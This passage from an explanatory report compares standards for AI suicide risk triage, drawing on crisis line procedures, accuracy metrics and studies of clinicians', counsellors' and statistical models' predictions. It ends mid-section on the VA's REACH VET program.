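# What AI suicide risk triage should be judged against

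## What suicide risk triage is and how its accuracy is measured

Suicide risk triage means deciding how urgently people who may be suicidal need help and what kind of help they get. Crisis line counsellors do it during calls or text conversations, and clinicians do it in emergency departments and psychiatric wards. Some crisis lines and health systems now use software for part of the work. Chatbot companies also face a version of this task, because their products have to respond when people mention suicidal thoughts.

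The people who triage suicide risk predict suicidal behaviour poorly, so it is unclear what standard AI should meet to do the same task. There are three competing standards. Prohibition would bar AI from deciding how urgently a suicidal person needs help or what response follows. A human-parity standard would allow AI to make these decisions once it performs at least as well as the people who make them now. An outcome-trial standard would allow this only once a study, preferably randomised, has shown that people fare better with AI triage. Comparing these standards requires knowing what a triage decision consists of and what it means for one to be accurate.

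### One contact, from first message to follow-up

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national crisis line, publishes its rules in enough detail to trace how it handles a single contact. Suppose a woman texts 988. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, her area code determines which state's counsellors see the message first. If none of them answers within about five minutes (two for a phone call), the message goes to a national backup centre. Routing depends on location and waiting time at this stage because nobody yet knows how much danger she is in.

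988 Lifeline counsellors must ask everyone who contacts the line, whatever their reason, whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide for counsellors, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* (2024), recommends asking within roughly the first five minutes, or the first five to seven messages. Under 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), if the person reports recent suicidal thoughts, the counsellor must complete a safety assessment, which covers their desire to die, their intent, their capability of acting on it, and their "buffers" (whatever holds them back). If the person has already harmed themselves, the counsellor must establish at once whether an attempt is in progress.

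The cut-off in this system is "imminent risk". A person meets it when the counsellor believes that her present state is closely connected in time to actions that could kill her. A stated desire and intent to die, together with the capability, can be enough. The definition includes no score or percentage. Crisis Text Line, a separate service with volunteer counsellors, uses a sequence of questions. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes counsellors asking, in order, about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means, and whether the person expects to act within 48 hours. If the answers suggest high risk, a supervisor joins the decision.

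Below the cut-off, the counsellor usually talks with the person, draws up a safety plan with her (a list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact) and offers a follow-up. Above it, the counsellor has to look for the least invasive response that will keep her safe. That may still be a safety plan, or it may be a mobile team of mental health workers or a friend who takes her to hospital. Active rescue means sending police or an ambulance, with her agreement where possible. Sending them without her agreement is a last resort, for when an attempt is already in progress or she cannot or will not act to keep herself safe.

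Afterwards the centre must confirm that the responders reached her, and a supervisor must review the decision, ideally within 72 hours. If she arrives at a hospital, clinicians assess her again. Many use a structured interview such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes as a common language for severity across providers.

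Most contacts fall well below the cut-off. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) compiled reports from centres in the network for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Of 1,968,317 answered calls, counsellors rated 66,209 (3.4%) as imminent risk, and 38,759 (2.0%) led to an emergency dispatch. About a quarter of the imminent-risk calls ended in a dispatch the caller had agreed to, and about another quarter in a dispatch the caller had not agreed to. In a further 8.4%, responders could not find the person. Centres keep these records differently, so the shares are approximate.

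Centres also seem to apply the cut-off differently. In a 2007 sample that Drapeau cites, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. The two may have had different callers, but the Lifeline itself believed at the time that centres differed substantially in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it. Anyone who wants AI to match the human cut-off therefore has to specify which centre's cut-off they mean.

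### Where AI can enter

Software can act at several points along this path, and a mistake costs something different at each.

The earliest triage happens in the queue. *Detecting Crisis*, Crisis Text Line's account of its own system as of about December 2017, describes an ensemble of deep neural networks that scored each texter's opening messages and moved high-risk texters to the front. A false flag makes someone else wait longer, while a texter the system misses stays in the ordinary order and a human still asks the questions.

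A model can also advise the counsellor during a conversation. Low and colleagues built one that estimates, part-way through, whether the conversation will end in a request for emergency services. They suggest that such a model could alert a supervisor sooner or offer a second opinion. It is unknown how many crisis lines use such models. Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) set out to review this question in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* and expect results by winter 2027.

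AI can also rate people who have not contacted anyone. Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run REACH VET, a program whose algorithm searches health records for the patients in the top 0.1% of estimated suicide risk. The cut-off is a fixed share of patients, whatever their absolute risk. Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) describes how a coordinator at each hospital receives the list and works with clinicians to contact those patients and offer them voluntary help. A second version came out in 2025. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that the developers of this version used data on more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors. Such a system depends on health records, but by the VA's figures, around 60% of veterans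 who died by suicide had received no VA health care in the two years before.

Finally, AI can answer the person directly, without a counsellor. Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed the published policies of the main chatbot companies as of February 2026. Anthropic, for example, used a classifier for suicide and self-harm that triggered a banner with crisis resources, while Google's Gemini redirected high-probability cases to such resources without continuing the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to police or connected the user to a human helper, so a chatbot's triage ended in a referral that the user had to follow up.

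### Recognition and prediction

Rating suicide risk can mean either recognising it or predicting it. Risk recognition is noticing that what a person says now shows suicidal thoughts, a plan or intent. Risk prediction is estimating whether that person will attempt or die by suicide within a stated period. An experienced clinician can check whether risk was recognised correctly by reading the transcript, but checking a prediction requires waiting to find out what the person did.

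Recognising expressed suicidal thoughts is very different from predicting suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded both whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. Of those who died, 41% had expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment. A program that recognised every expressed suicidal thought without error would therefore still miss more than half of the deaths. It would also flag many people who survive. In the studies that followed groups over time, for nine years on average, 1.7% of those with suicidal thoughts died by suicide. The exact figures deserve little weight, because results varied widely between studies and follow-up over years is a poor guide to a single night on a crisis line, but the argument does not depend on them.

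Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) give some reasons for the gap in *Suicide risk assessment*. Roughly half or more of suicidal people tell nobody. Suicidal thoughts can rise and fall quickly, so an assessment goes out of date. In the studies they cite, between 11% and 17% of respondents reported having neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt.

The reverse inference also fails, because a model that uses health records can place a patient in the top risk tier without any statement from that patient. Even if the model ranks patients very well, that isn't evidence that it could recognize a veiled reference to suicide in a text message.

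Recognition is still useful. Teismann and colleagues compare it with the treatment of chest pain, where doctors respond to the severity of the symptoms without first estimating who will die. On this view, a counsellor can act on a serious threat without claiming to know what will happen. They concede that most people who present as severely suicidal will not die in the near term, and that compulsory measures therefore remain as hard to justify as before.

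A triage system's reported accuracy depends on the standard used to score its judgements. Crisis Text Line reported that its 2017 model identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk. But the model had learned from tags that counsellors attached to conversations afterwards, and the charity reports no check against what texters later did. Low and colleagues instead scored their model on whether the service requested emergency help. By that standard, flagging a conversation counts as correct even if a supervisor sent an ambulance to someone who would have been safe without it. They also compared those conversations only with ones in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe, which leaves out the middle cases that counsellors find hardest to judge.

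### Measuring accuracy: a worked example

Suppose a service applies some method, human or software, to 100,000 contacts and later learns what became of every one of them. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the method had flagged; here it is 50%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the method had not flagged; here it is 85%. These are realistic values. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, found a pooled sensitivity of 44% and a pooled specificity of 84%. (McHugh's 41% above is also a sensitivity, with expressed suicidal thoughts as the flag.)

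How useful the flags are depends on a third quantity, the base rate, which is the share of the group that has the outcome in the stated period. The table shows the same method applied to two outcomes, death by suicide and any suicidal act (an attempt or a death).

| | Death by suicide | Any suicidal act |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 9,000 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 9% |
| Flagged, with the outcome | 50 | 4,500 |
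| Missed | 50 | 4,500 |
| Flagged, without the outcome | 14,985 | 13,650 |
| Positive predictive value | about 0.3% | about 25% |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. For deaths, the method flags 15,035 people and 50 of them die, so there are about 300 false flags for each correct one. For suicidal acts there are three. The method has not improved between the two columns; the outcome has become more common. In general,

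PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

When the outcome is rare, the second term in the square brackets is much larger than the first, so even a very accurate test has a low PPV. Teismann and colleagues quote a calculation for a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Its PPV is 96% in a group where 20,000 people per 100,000 die by suicide, but only 1.3% in the general US population, where the rate is 13 per 100,000.

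A shorter prediction period also lowers the base rate, which is a difficulty for triage because it usually concerns immediate risk. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left psychiatric hospital. They estimated about 77 false flags for each correct one over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day.

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice both vary with the population. McHugh and colleagues found that expressed suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity of 46% among psychiatric patients and 22% among other people. The table also ignores the help that follows a flag, so if a counsellor's response keeps someone alive, that person is counted among the 14,985.

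Researchers often report a single number instead, the AUC. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome ranks above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, the method flags only the person with the outcome in 42.5% of such pairs (0.50 × 0.85), only the person without it in 7.5%, and both or neither in the remaining half. Counting ties as half right, the AUC is 0.675. It is the same in both columns because the calculation doesn't use the base rate, so a crisis line cannot work out from the AUC alone how many of its flags will be false.

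Plain accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, misleads in a different way. In the example, a method that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate about deaths but would miss every one. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports 90.2% accuracy for an earlier version of its queue model, from 2017 or before, on more than 45,000 conversations. That figure alone does not show how many of the people at risk the model found.

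Whether 300 false flags for each correct one is too many depends on what a flag leads to. That ratio may be tolerable if flagged texts only move up a queue, but it is much harder to defend if police are sent to people's homes. Statisticians quantify this trade-off with the threshold probability, the risk above which a given response does more good than harm, and with net benefit, a score that uses that threshold to weigh false flags against correct ones.

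## How well clinicians and crisis counsellors predict suicidal behaviour

How hard a human-parity standard would be to meet depends on how well people do the task now. In direct tests, some clinicians and counsellors do little better than guessing and others do clearly better, and much depends on where they work. Researchers often give a less favourable account, describing human prediction as barely better than guessing. In Healio's *Researchers create suicide risk prediction model using EHR data* (2020), the Harvard psychiatrist Jordan Smoller said that clinicians' ability to predict suicide is "only slightly better than chance". *Predicting suicide attempts in a high-risk clinical cohort of adolescents using machine-learning* (2026) describes both clinical judgement and structured tools the same way. If that is right, software would meet the standard by doing slightly better than chance.

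### Where the claim comes from

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis by Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, is the usual source for the claim. It pooled 3,428 estimates of how strongly a risk factor predicted later suicidal thoughts or behaviour, drawn from 365 studies from the previous 50 years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, and it had not improved over that time. No category of risk factor did much better.

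These estimates mostly concern one risk factor at a time, such as a diagnosis or an earlier attempt, whereas a clinician rating a patient can consider the diagnosis, the history and what the patient has just said together. Franklin and colleagues noted in their meta-analysis that researchers had rarely studied risk factors in combination, and that their own results applied only within very narrow limits. Social Work Today quoted Franklin in 2016 as saying that the primary purpose was "to estimate the power and accuracy of these risk factors". The meta-analysis therefore covers the information that clinicians base their judgements on. Woodford, Spittal and colleagues report in *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* that neither this meta-analysis nor six other reviews from the same period included any study of clinicians' unassisted predictions.

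Weak risk factors can predict suicide better together than alone. Ten factors that each had an AUC of 0.58, which is close to chance, would together reach an AUC of about 0.75 if they were independent and had bell-shaped distributions. Real risk factors overlap a great deal, so the actual gain is smaller. Corke and colleagues found that models with two or three factors predicted suicide about as well as longer ones, except when machine learning combined the factors. But their pooled AUC, across 102 models that combined factors or relied on clinical judgement, was 0.79. That figure is probably too high, because researchers tested most of the models on the same data they had used to fit them. Even so, it shows that the accuracy of single factors is a poor guide to the accuracy of a judgement that uses several.

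A triage decision concerns the coming hours or weeks, but the average study in the Franklin meta-analysis lasted nearly ten years.

### Hospital clinicians and repeat self-harm

Woodford and colleagues carried out the first meta-analysis of clinicians' own predictions. They searched for studies up to January 2016 and found five papers and a thesis, which contained eight sets of ratings. Five of these sets came from the emergency departments of British general hospitals. In each of the eight, clinicians had sorted patients by risk without a formal instrument, and researchers then checked who harmed themselves over the following months. Most of the studies counted any self-harm, regardless of intent, so the outcome is broader than suicidal acts.

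Across 22,499 predictions, the pooled sensitivity was 31%, the specificity 85% and the PPV 22%. One study counted hospital visits, so the number of people is smaller. Self-harm followed 14.4% of the predictions, so picking patients at random would have given a PPV of about 14%, and the clinicians did not do much better. Their AUC, calculated as in the worked example above, was 0.58. Clinicians had rated about 70% of the people who harmed themselves again as low risk, and Woodford and colleagues concluded that the ratings were too inaccurate for deciding who gets aftercare or who can safely go home.

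The pooled sensitivity of 31% averages results from studies with very different cut-offs for high risk, which limits its use as a human benchmark. Trainee psychiatrists in one British study rated only 7.6% of their patients as high risk and identified 12% of those who later harmed themselves. In another study, the researchers counted moderate ratings as high, which put 65.8% of visits in the high-risk group and raised the sensitivity to 85%. The PPV was nearly the same in both studies, at 23% and 22%. It was between 20% and 25% in seven of the eight sets, and the exception involved only seven high-risk patients. Adding up the raw counts instead of treating each set as a separate study gives a sensitivity of 52%, because the study with the low cut-off supplied so many of the predictions.

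Skill also seems to vary. In the emergency department of a US veterans' hospital, 7.1% of patients attempted suicide within two years, and the PPV of a high-risk rating was 25%, or three and a half times the base rate. In the British hospitals, the PPV was at most about 1.7 times the base rate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the veterans' figures come from the thesis and the outcome and follow-up differed.

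Formal scales also predict suicidal behaviour poorly. Much the same team pooled studies of suicide risk scales in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues) and found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm, which fell to 16.1% in the high-quality studies. The self-harm figures look similar to the clinicians' 22%, but PPV depends on the base rate and the groups were different, so the comparison does not show whether scales predict better than clinicians. Carter and colleagues concluded that no high-risk classification was clinically useful.

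Both reviews emphasise that the base rate limits PPV, whether a person or a tool makes the prediction. Woodford and colleagues calculated how accurate a rating would have to be to meet their minimum standard for usefulness. A high-risk rating would have to be five times as common among people who go on to harm themselves as among everyone else, and a low-risk rating a tenth as common. This requires a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 82%, which would mean identifying three times as many of the people who will harm themselves as clinicians do now, with about as many false positives. At a base rate of 14.4%, the PPV would still be only 46%.

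### Clinicians' ratings and deaths by suicide

Suicide is far less common than self-harm, so it is harder to predict. Corke and colleagues assessed predictions of suicide using odds ratios, which compare the odds of suicide in a high-risk group with the odds in the lower-risk group. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the rating carried no information. The odds ratio was 4.7 for clinical judgement, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.1 to 10.9, and 11.6 for machine learning, with an interval of 6.0 to 22.3. The difference was not statistically significant.

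The comparison also gives machine learning an unfair advantage because its models, unlike clinicians' ratings, had been tuned to the deaths they were then scored on. Some of the machine-learning studies counted clinic visits instead of people, so a patient who attended often and later died could count several times. Corke and colleagues called the superiority of machine learning unproven, and a newer meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), found the algorithms no better than traditional risk scales.

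An odds ratio of 4.7 is well above chance, but because suicide is rare, the positive predictive value (PPV) can still be very low. Corke and colleagues found a PPV of 2.8% across 36 cohort studies of all kinds of prediction, so about 97% of flagged people did not die by suicide.

Data from the VA show the same pattern over a period closer to the one that matters for triage. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) examined 269,374 evaluations of 153,736 patients from late 2019 to the end of 2020. VA clinicians do this evaluation when a patient screens positive for suicide risk, and sometimes at other times. They work through a list of warning signs, risk factors and protective factors, then use their judgement to rate acute (short-term) and chronic (long-term) risk as low, intermediate or high. The table compares the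 acute ratings with deaths in the next 30 days.

| Acute risk rating | Evaluations | Suicides within 30 days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,183 | 24 | 1 in 799 |
| Intermediate | 63,282 | 47 | 1 in 1,346 |
| Low | 186,743 | 73 | 1 in 2,558 |

Suicide rates rose with the clinicians' risk ratings, and the rate after a high rating was about three times the rate after a low one. But half of the deaths came after a low rating, because so many patients were rated low. The AUC is about 0.60, calculated from counts of evaluations, and some patients had more than one evaluation. Of the 385 people who died by suicide within a year, 133 had at some point received a low rating for both acute and chronic risk.

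Saulnier and colleagues then accounted for patients' demographics, diagnoses and the individual items on the form, and found that the ratings no longer predicted suicide over 30 days. This suggests that the ratings added little to what the clinicians had already written down, although with only 144 deaths the estimate is imprecise. Clinicians may also have given weight to the wrong things. The form lists 14 protective factors, such as social support and hope for the future, and none of them predicted a lower risk of suicide in the adjusted analysis.

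These clinicians had to judge risk within a group that was already at high risk, which is harder than separating patients in trouble from those who are not. Suicide was almost seven times as common after a first evaluation as among veterans generally.

### Clinicians and models on the same patients

Testing a clinician in one hospital and a model in another is a poor way to find out which predicts better. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, tested both on the same 1,818 adults, who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems between 2015 and 2017. Before each patient left, the treating clinician estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within one month and within six months, in steps of ten percentage points. The patient filled in a questionnaire on a tablet, which took 25 minutes on average and included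 two reaction-time tests. A separate algorithm calculated a score from the patient's earlier health records.

About 13% of patients attempted suicide within one month and 22% within six months. The clinicians' answers had an AUC of 0.67 at one month and 0.60 at six months. The health records alone had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.65, and the questionnaire alone had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77. The best combinations reached 0.78 at one month and 0.79 at six months.

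Nock and colleagues describe the clinicians' assessments as "not much better than chance". That is fair for the six-month score of 0.60, whose uncertainty extends almost down to 0.5 (chance), but harsh for the one-month score of 0.67, which means the clinicians' answers ranked about two in three pairs of patients correctly. However, the 0.67 partly reflects statistical modelling, because the researchers fed all of each clinician's answers, including the clinician's confidence and any recent suicidal thoughts the patient had, into a model and scored its predictions.

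Adding clinicians' answers to the health-record score raised the one-month AUC from 0.71 to 0.75, so clinicians had noticed something that the records did not contain. Adding them to the questionnaire raised it by only 0.01. Patients had also reported on the tablet most of what clinicians picked up in conversation. Nock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often disclose sensitive matters more readily to a computer than to a clinician.

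Nock's team also draws a more hopeful conclusion about PPV than Woodford and colleagues. Its best one-month model classed roughly the top quarter of patients as high-risk, and 30.7% of them attempted suicide within the month. Nock's team considers a PPV above 20–30% good enough to act on, while Woodford and colleagues dismissed a PPV of 22%. The two teams disagree mainly about what flagging a patient should decide. Woodford's team wanted it to determine who gets aftercare at all. Nock's team thought that help that takes few resources, such as a safety plan, was worth offering to every patient in the department, and would use the model only to ration intensive help such as hospital admission.

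A larger study from the same hospital system shows how much the setting matters. Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues studied 89,957 patients and 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals between 2019 and 2023, as summarised in *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025). The clinicians followed a standard sequence of questions, then rated each patient's overall risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared these ratings with later emergency department visits for a suicide attempt, and also built models from the 87 items clinicians recorded during the assessment.

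| Setting | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinician's rating | AUC of model using the recorded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The outpatient clinicians' 0.77 is well above chance and as good as the questionnaire's score in the Nock study. The emergency clinicians' 0.60 is much closer to the usual description, "slightly better than chance", which Smoller, a co-author of both studies, gave Healio in 2020.

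The models did better in every setting, using information that the clinicians had collected. The clinicians lost accuracy when they condensed patients' answers into a four-point rating, partly because such a scale leaves many patients tied. The rest of the loss suggests that people are worse at weighing dozens of answers than at obtaining them, which fits the VA result above. An earlier Australian study, *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks* (Tran, Luo and colleagues, 2014), also found that a model beat clinicians. It compared a model based on medical records with clinicians' ratings from an 18-point checklist.

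This comparison is weaker evidence about AI triage than it seems, because the 0.87 was achieved with a human getting the answers. Software that replaced the clinician altogether would have to get truthful answers from a distressed person itself before combining them.

### Crisis line counsellors

Crisis counsellors' ratings have some predictive value, even though counsellors have less information than hospital clinicians. They often know only what the caller tells them, and they may have only minutes to make a rating.

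*Relationship between Veterans Crisis Line risk rating and subsequent suicidal self-directed violence* (2023) followed veterans who called the Veterans Crisis Line in 2018. Callers rated at high or moderate risk had 4.02 times the odds of a suicidal act over the next 12 months, compared with callers rated lower. Guessing would have produced an odds ratio of about 1, and the 95% confidence interval was 3.75 to 4.30, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. The rating worked about equally well for men and women. The odds ratio alone cannot be used to work out how many of the suicidal acts the counsellors anticipated.

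Suicide rates after calls to the Veterans Crisis Line are high by ordinary standards, but suicide is still rare enough to be hard to predict. Hannemann, Katz and colleagues, in *Suicide mortality and related behavior following calls to the Veterans Crisis Line*, tracked 158,927 VA patients who first called between 2010 and 2015. Their annualised suicide rate was 797 per 100,000 in the month after the call and 298 per 100,000 over the full 12 months. Callers rated as high or moderate risk were more likely to die by suicide.

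An annual rate of 797 per 100,000 means that about 66 of every 100,000 callers died by suicide within the month. Even if the callers a counsellor rated as high-risk had four times that risk, fewer than three in 1,000 of them would die by suicide in that month.

The fullest accuracy figures for a hotline come from Beijing. *Predictive value of suicidal risk assessment* (Tong, Yin and colleagues, 2023) covers distressed callers to China's largest suicide prevention hotline from 2015 to 2017. The hotline fully assessed 21,346 of them on a standard 12-element scale with a maximum score of 16. A score of 8 or more meant high risk, 4 to 7 moderate and 3 or less low. The researchers tried to follow all the high-risk callers and half of the others for a year, and reached 8,869.

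Tong and colleagues found that 15.1% of the high-risk callers they followed attempted or died by suicide, compared with 5.1% of moderate-risk callers and 1.3% of low-risk callers. After weighting the results to represent everyone assessed, they estimated that a high-risk score had a sensitivity of 56.4%, a specificity of 74.9% and a PPV of 14.4%. These figures imply that about 7% of all callers attempted or died by suicide, so the rate among high-risk callers was about twice the overall rate. The AUC for the three risk levels is roughly 0.69, higher than that of the emergency clinicians in the Bentley study.

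The Beijing counsellors asked callers about set topics and the total score determined the risk level, so the result is evidence about counsellors using a structured scale, not about their unaided judgement. Follow-up was also uneven. The researchers reached about 70% of the high-risk callers, and those they missed may have fared differently.

These accuracy figures also describe only callers whose risk somebody assessed. A counsellor who never raises the subject of suicide makes no prediction to score, and some services let counsellors decide whether to ask. For *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* (2019), Heinz, Mergl and colleagues surveyed 893 counsellors at Germany's main crisis line in 2012. Only one said they asked about suicide in every call. About 36% asked when they became suspicious, 38% asked when the signs mounted during the conversation, and 26% waited for the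 caller to mention it.

Of the counsellors who considered themselves very well informed about suicide, 16% left it to the caller to raise the subject, compared with 33% of those who felt less well informed. The German line favours non-directive listening and did not require a standard risk assessment, so its counsellors' habits are weak evidence about a service such as 988, whose rules require counsellors to ask about suicide. The survey also relied on counsellors' own accounts of what they did, and only about one in ten of the line's counsellors took part. But it shows that a hotline's real sensitivity can be well below that of its risk scale. If counsellors never put the scale's questions to half of the callers at risk, a scale with a sensitivity of 56% would identify about 28% of all callers at risk.

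### When help prevents the predicted act

All of these figures can understate how well clinicians predict suicidal behaviour, because people rated high-risk tend to get more help. If the help works, some of the suicidal acts that the clinician predicted never happen, and those correct judgements count as false positives. A clinician who identified every future attempt and prevented them all would have a PPV of zero.

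In the Nock study, clinicians estimated how likely a patient was to attempt suicide if untreated, but the researchers scored these estimates against what happened to patients who often did receive treatment. A clinician who wrote "80%", admitted the patient and so prevented an attempt would have lowered the measured AUC.

Woodford and colleagues argue that treatment prevents too little self-harm to explain clinicians' low positive predictive value. Many patients never attend the aftercare that hospitals arrange for them; in one older study, half attended no outpatient appointments. In pooled trials, psychological and social treatments reduced the rate of repeat self-harm only from 20.5% to 18.0%. The most effective kind, cognitive behavioural therapy, reduced it from 41.1% to 31.2%.

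Suppose, generously, that every high-risk patient in the meta-analysis had received a treatment that prevented self-harm in ten of every 100 people. Counting those prevented cases as correct predictions would raise the PPV from 22% to 32%, the sensitivity from 31% to about 38%, and the AUC from 0.58 to about 0.63. Clinicians' predictions would look noticeably better, but about two-thirds of their high-risk ratings would still be false positives.

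This argument is convincing for outpatient aftercare over a year, but weaker for hospital admission and active rescue, which can physically prevent an attempt while they last. Saulnier and colleagues note that hospitals severely restrict access to lethal means, and that veterans with a high rating were probably more likely to be in hospital. If many of them spent part of the 30 days on a ward, the suicide rate of one in 799 understates the danger their clinicians saw. Nock and colleagues expect the distortion to be slight, because the available evidence does not show that admission strongly prevents suicide. But as Woodford and colleagues point out, no randomised trial has tested whether psychiatric admission reduces suicide or self-harm, so its effect on these accuracy figures is also unknown.

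The distortion also probably lowers clinicians' measured accuracy more than models'. In the Nock and Bentley studies, clinicians' judgement influenced patients' care, but the researchers calculated the models' predictions afterwards, so those predictions could not. Help that followed a clinician's high rating could prevent an attempt and make the rating look wrong. This affected the models too, since they flag many of the same people, but they could also be right about patients whom the clinician had overlooked and nobody had helped. The difference may explain part of the models' measured advantage. If a hospital began to act on a model's flags, the model's measured accuracy would tend to fall for the same reason.

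The ratings could also look better than they are, because clinicians keep a closer watch on patients they worry about, so an attempt by one of those patients is more likely to reach the medical record. None of these studies can separate this effect from the opposite one, and withholding help to test the predictions would be indefensible.

### How far from chance

In emergency departments, clinicians' ratings mostly have AUCs around 0.60, so the usual claim that they predict "slightly better than chance" is reasonable there. The Beijing hotline's scale, with an AUC of about 0.69, and outpatient clinicians, at 0.77, do clearly better than that.

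Emergency clinicians may be just as skilled as outpatient clinicians but have patients who are harder to rank. Ranking people is easier when they differ a lot. Most outpatients are in no immediate danger, so the few who are stand out, but nearly everyone who comes to an emergency department because of a suicidal crisis has the main warning signs. Corke and colleagues found that statistical models also performed worse among people who had already harmed themselves. Past self-harm was the most common predictor in those models, and it cannot separate people who all have it. The gap in the Bentley study fits this explanation, because its outpatient and emergency clinicians worked in the same hospital system and used the same form. Outpatient clinicians may also know their patients better.

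PPV depends on how common the outcome is as well as on how well clinicians rank patients, so the low PPV for suicide should not be called "near chance". A rough calculation with the Bentley figures illustrates this. If ratings follow a bell curve and clinicians in both settings flag 10% of the people who will not attempt suicide, the outpatient clinicians would catch about 40% of those who will, and the emergency clinicians about 18%. The outpatient clinicians rank patients much better, yet only one in 200 of their flags would be correct, compared with one in 24 of the emergency flags, because attempts are 20 times rarer among their patients.

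None of these studies tests the most important judgement on a crisis line, which is whether a person is likely to act within hours. The shortest follow-up is about a month, and most are much longer. A counsellor may well be right to send an ambulance during an attempt, but if the person survives and makes no further attempt, a 12-month accuracy study would count the counsellor's high-risk rating as a false positive.

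## How well statistical and AI models predict what people later do

Statistical models ranked patients by risk better than clinicians did in the Nock and Bentley studies, but clinicians predict these outcomes poorly. At a typical cut-off, models built from health records miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and most of the people they flag do neither. They also tend to be less accurate for patients already in crisis, who are the main concern of triage. Newer AI models that analyse recorded crisis calls have scored well, but only on small or artificially balanced samples from one hotline in Beijing.

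### From past visits to a risk score

A health-record model uses a patient's history to estimate the probability of an outcome such as a suicide attempt. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes one built from nearly 20 million visits by about 3 million patients in seven US health systems between 2009 and 2015. The visits were either to mental health clinics or to primary care clinics that recorded a mental health diagnosis.

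For every visit, the researchers converted up to five years of earlier records into yes-or-no variables. For depression, for example, they separately recorded whether a diagnosis appeared in the past 90 days, the past year and the past five years. They treated medication, hospital care and answers to a depression questionnaire similarly. Including combinations of these variables, they had 313 possible predictors.

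They then checked which visits were followed by a suicide attempt or a suicide within 90 days, and fitted the model to a random 65% of the visits. Fitting gives each predictor a weight and drops predictors that add little. To score a new visit, the model adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability. They tested the model on the other 35%.

A risk score affects a patient's care only if the health system attaches a response to it. Simon and colleagues suggested a structured risk assessment for patients whose predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days was above 5%, roughly the top 5% of mental health visits. They suggested a safety plan when the predicted risk was above 10%, roughly the top 1% of visits.

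In the mental health clinics, the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk preceded 43% of the attempts and 48% of the deaths. The AUC was 0.85 for attempts and 0.86 for deaths. Simon said such tools were "now accurate enough to help clinicians identify people at high risk" in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Using Electronic Health Records*, an announcement by NIMH, the US mental health research agency that funded the work.

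A suicide attempt followed within 90 days of 5.4% of the visits in the top 5% of predicted risk, and a suicide followed 0.26%. That is about 18 false flags for each attempt and about 380 for each death. Simon and colleagues conceded that this would be inadequate for a diagnostic test, but pointed out that doctors accept similar figures from tools that predict strokes and heart disease, often over many years instead of 90 days.

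Most of the strongest predictors were familiar ones, such as an earlier attempt, a substance use diagnosis or a recent psychiatric admission. The model's advantage was combining them the same way every time. Other models have included less obvious predictors. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* (2020), which trained a model separately in each of five health systems, lists an abscess of the hand among its influential predictors. The models' average AUC was 0.73.

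AUCs from different studies are hard to compare, so a lower AUC doesn't make this a worse model than Simon's. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* (2024) gives two reasons. Simon's team scored visits instead of patients, which changes the AUC and gives more weight to people who attend often. The AUC also depends on the outcome being predicted. On veterans' records, one method had an AUC of 0.74 for a broader combined outcome but 0.67 for suicide alone.

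### How the cut-off limits what a model can catch

The share of cases a model catches depends heavily on how many people it flags. The VA program REACH VET is an extreme example, because it flags only the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* describes its original model, which used 61 variables and ran monthly.

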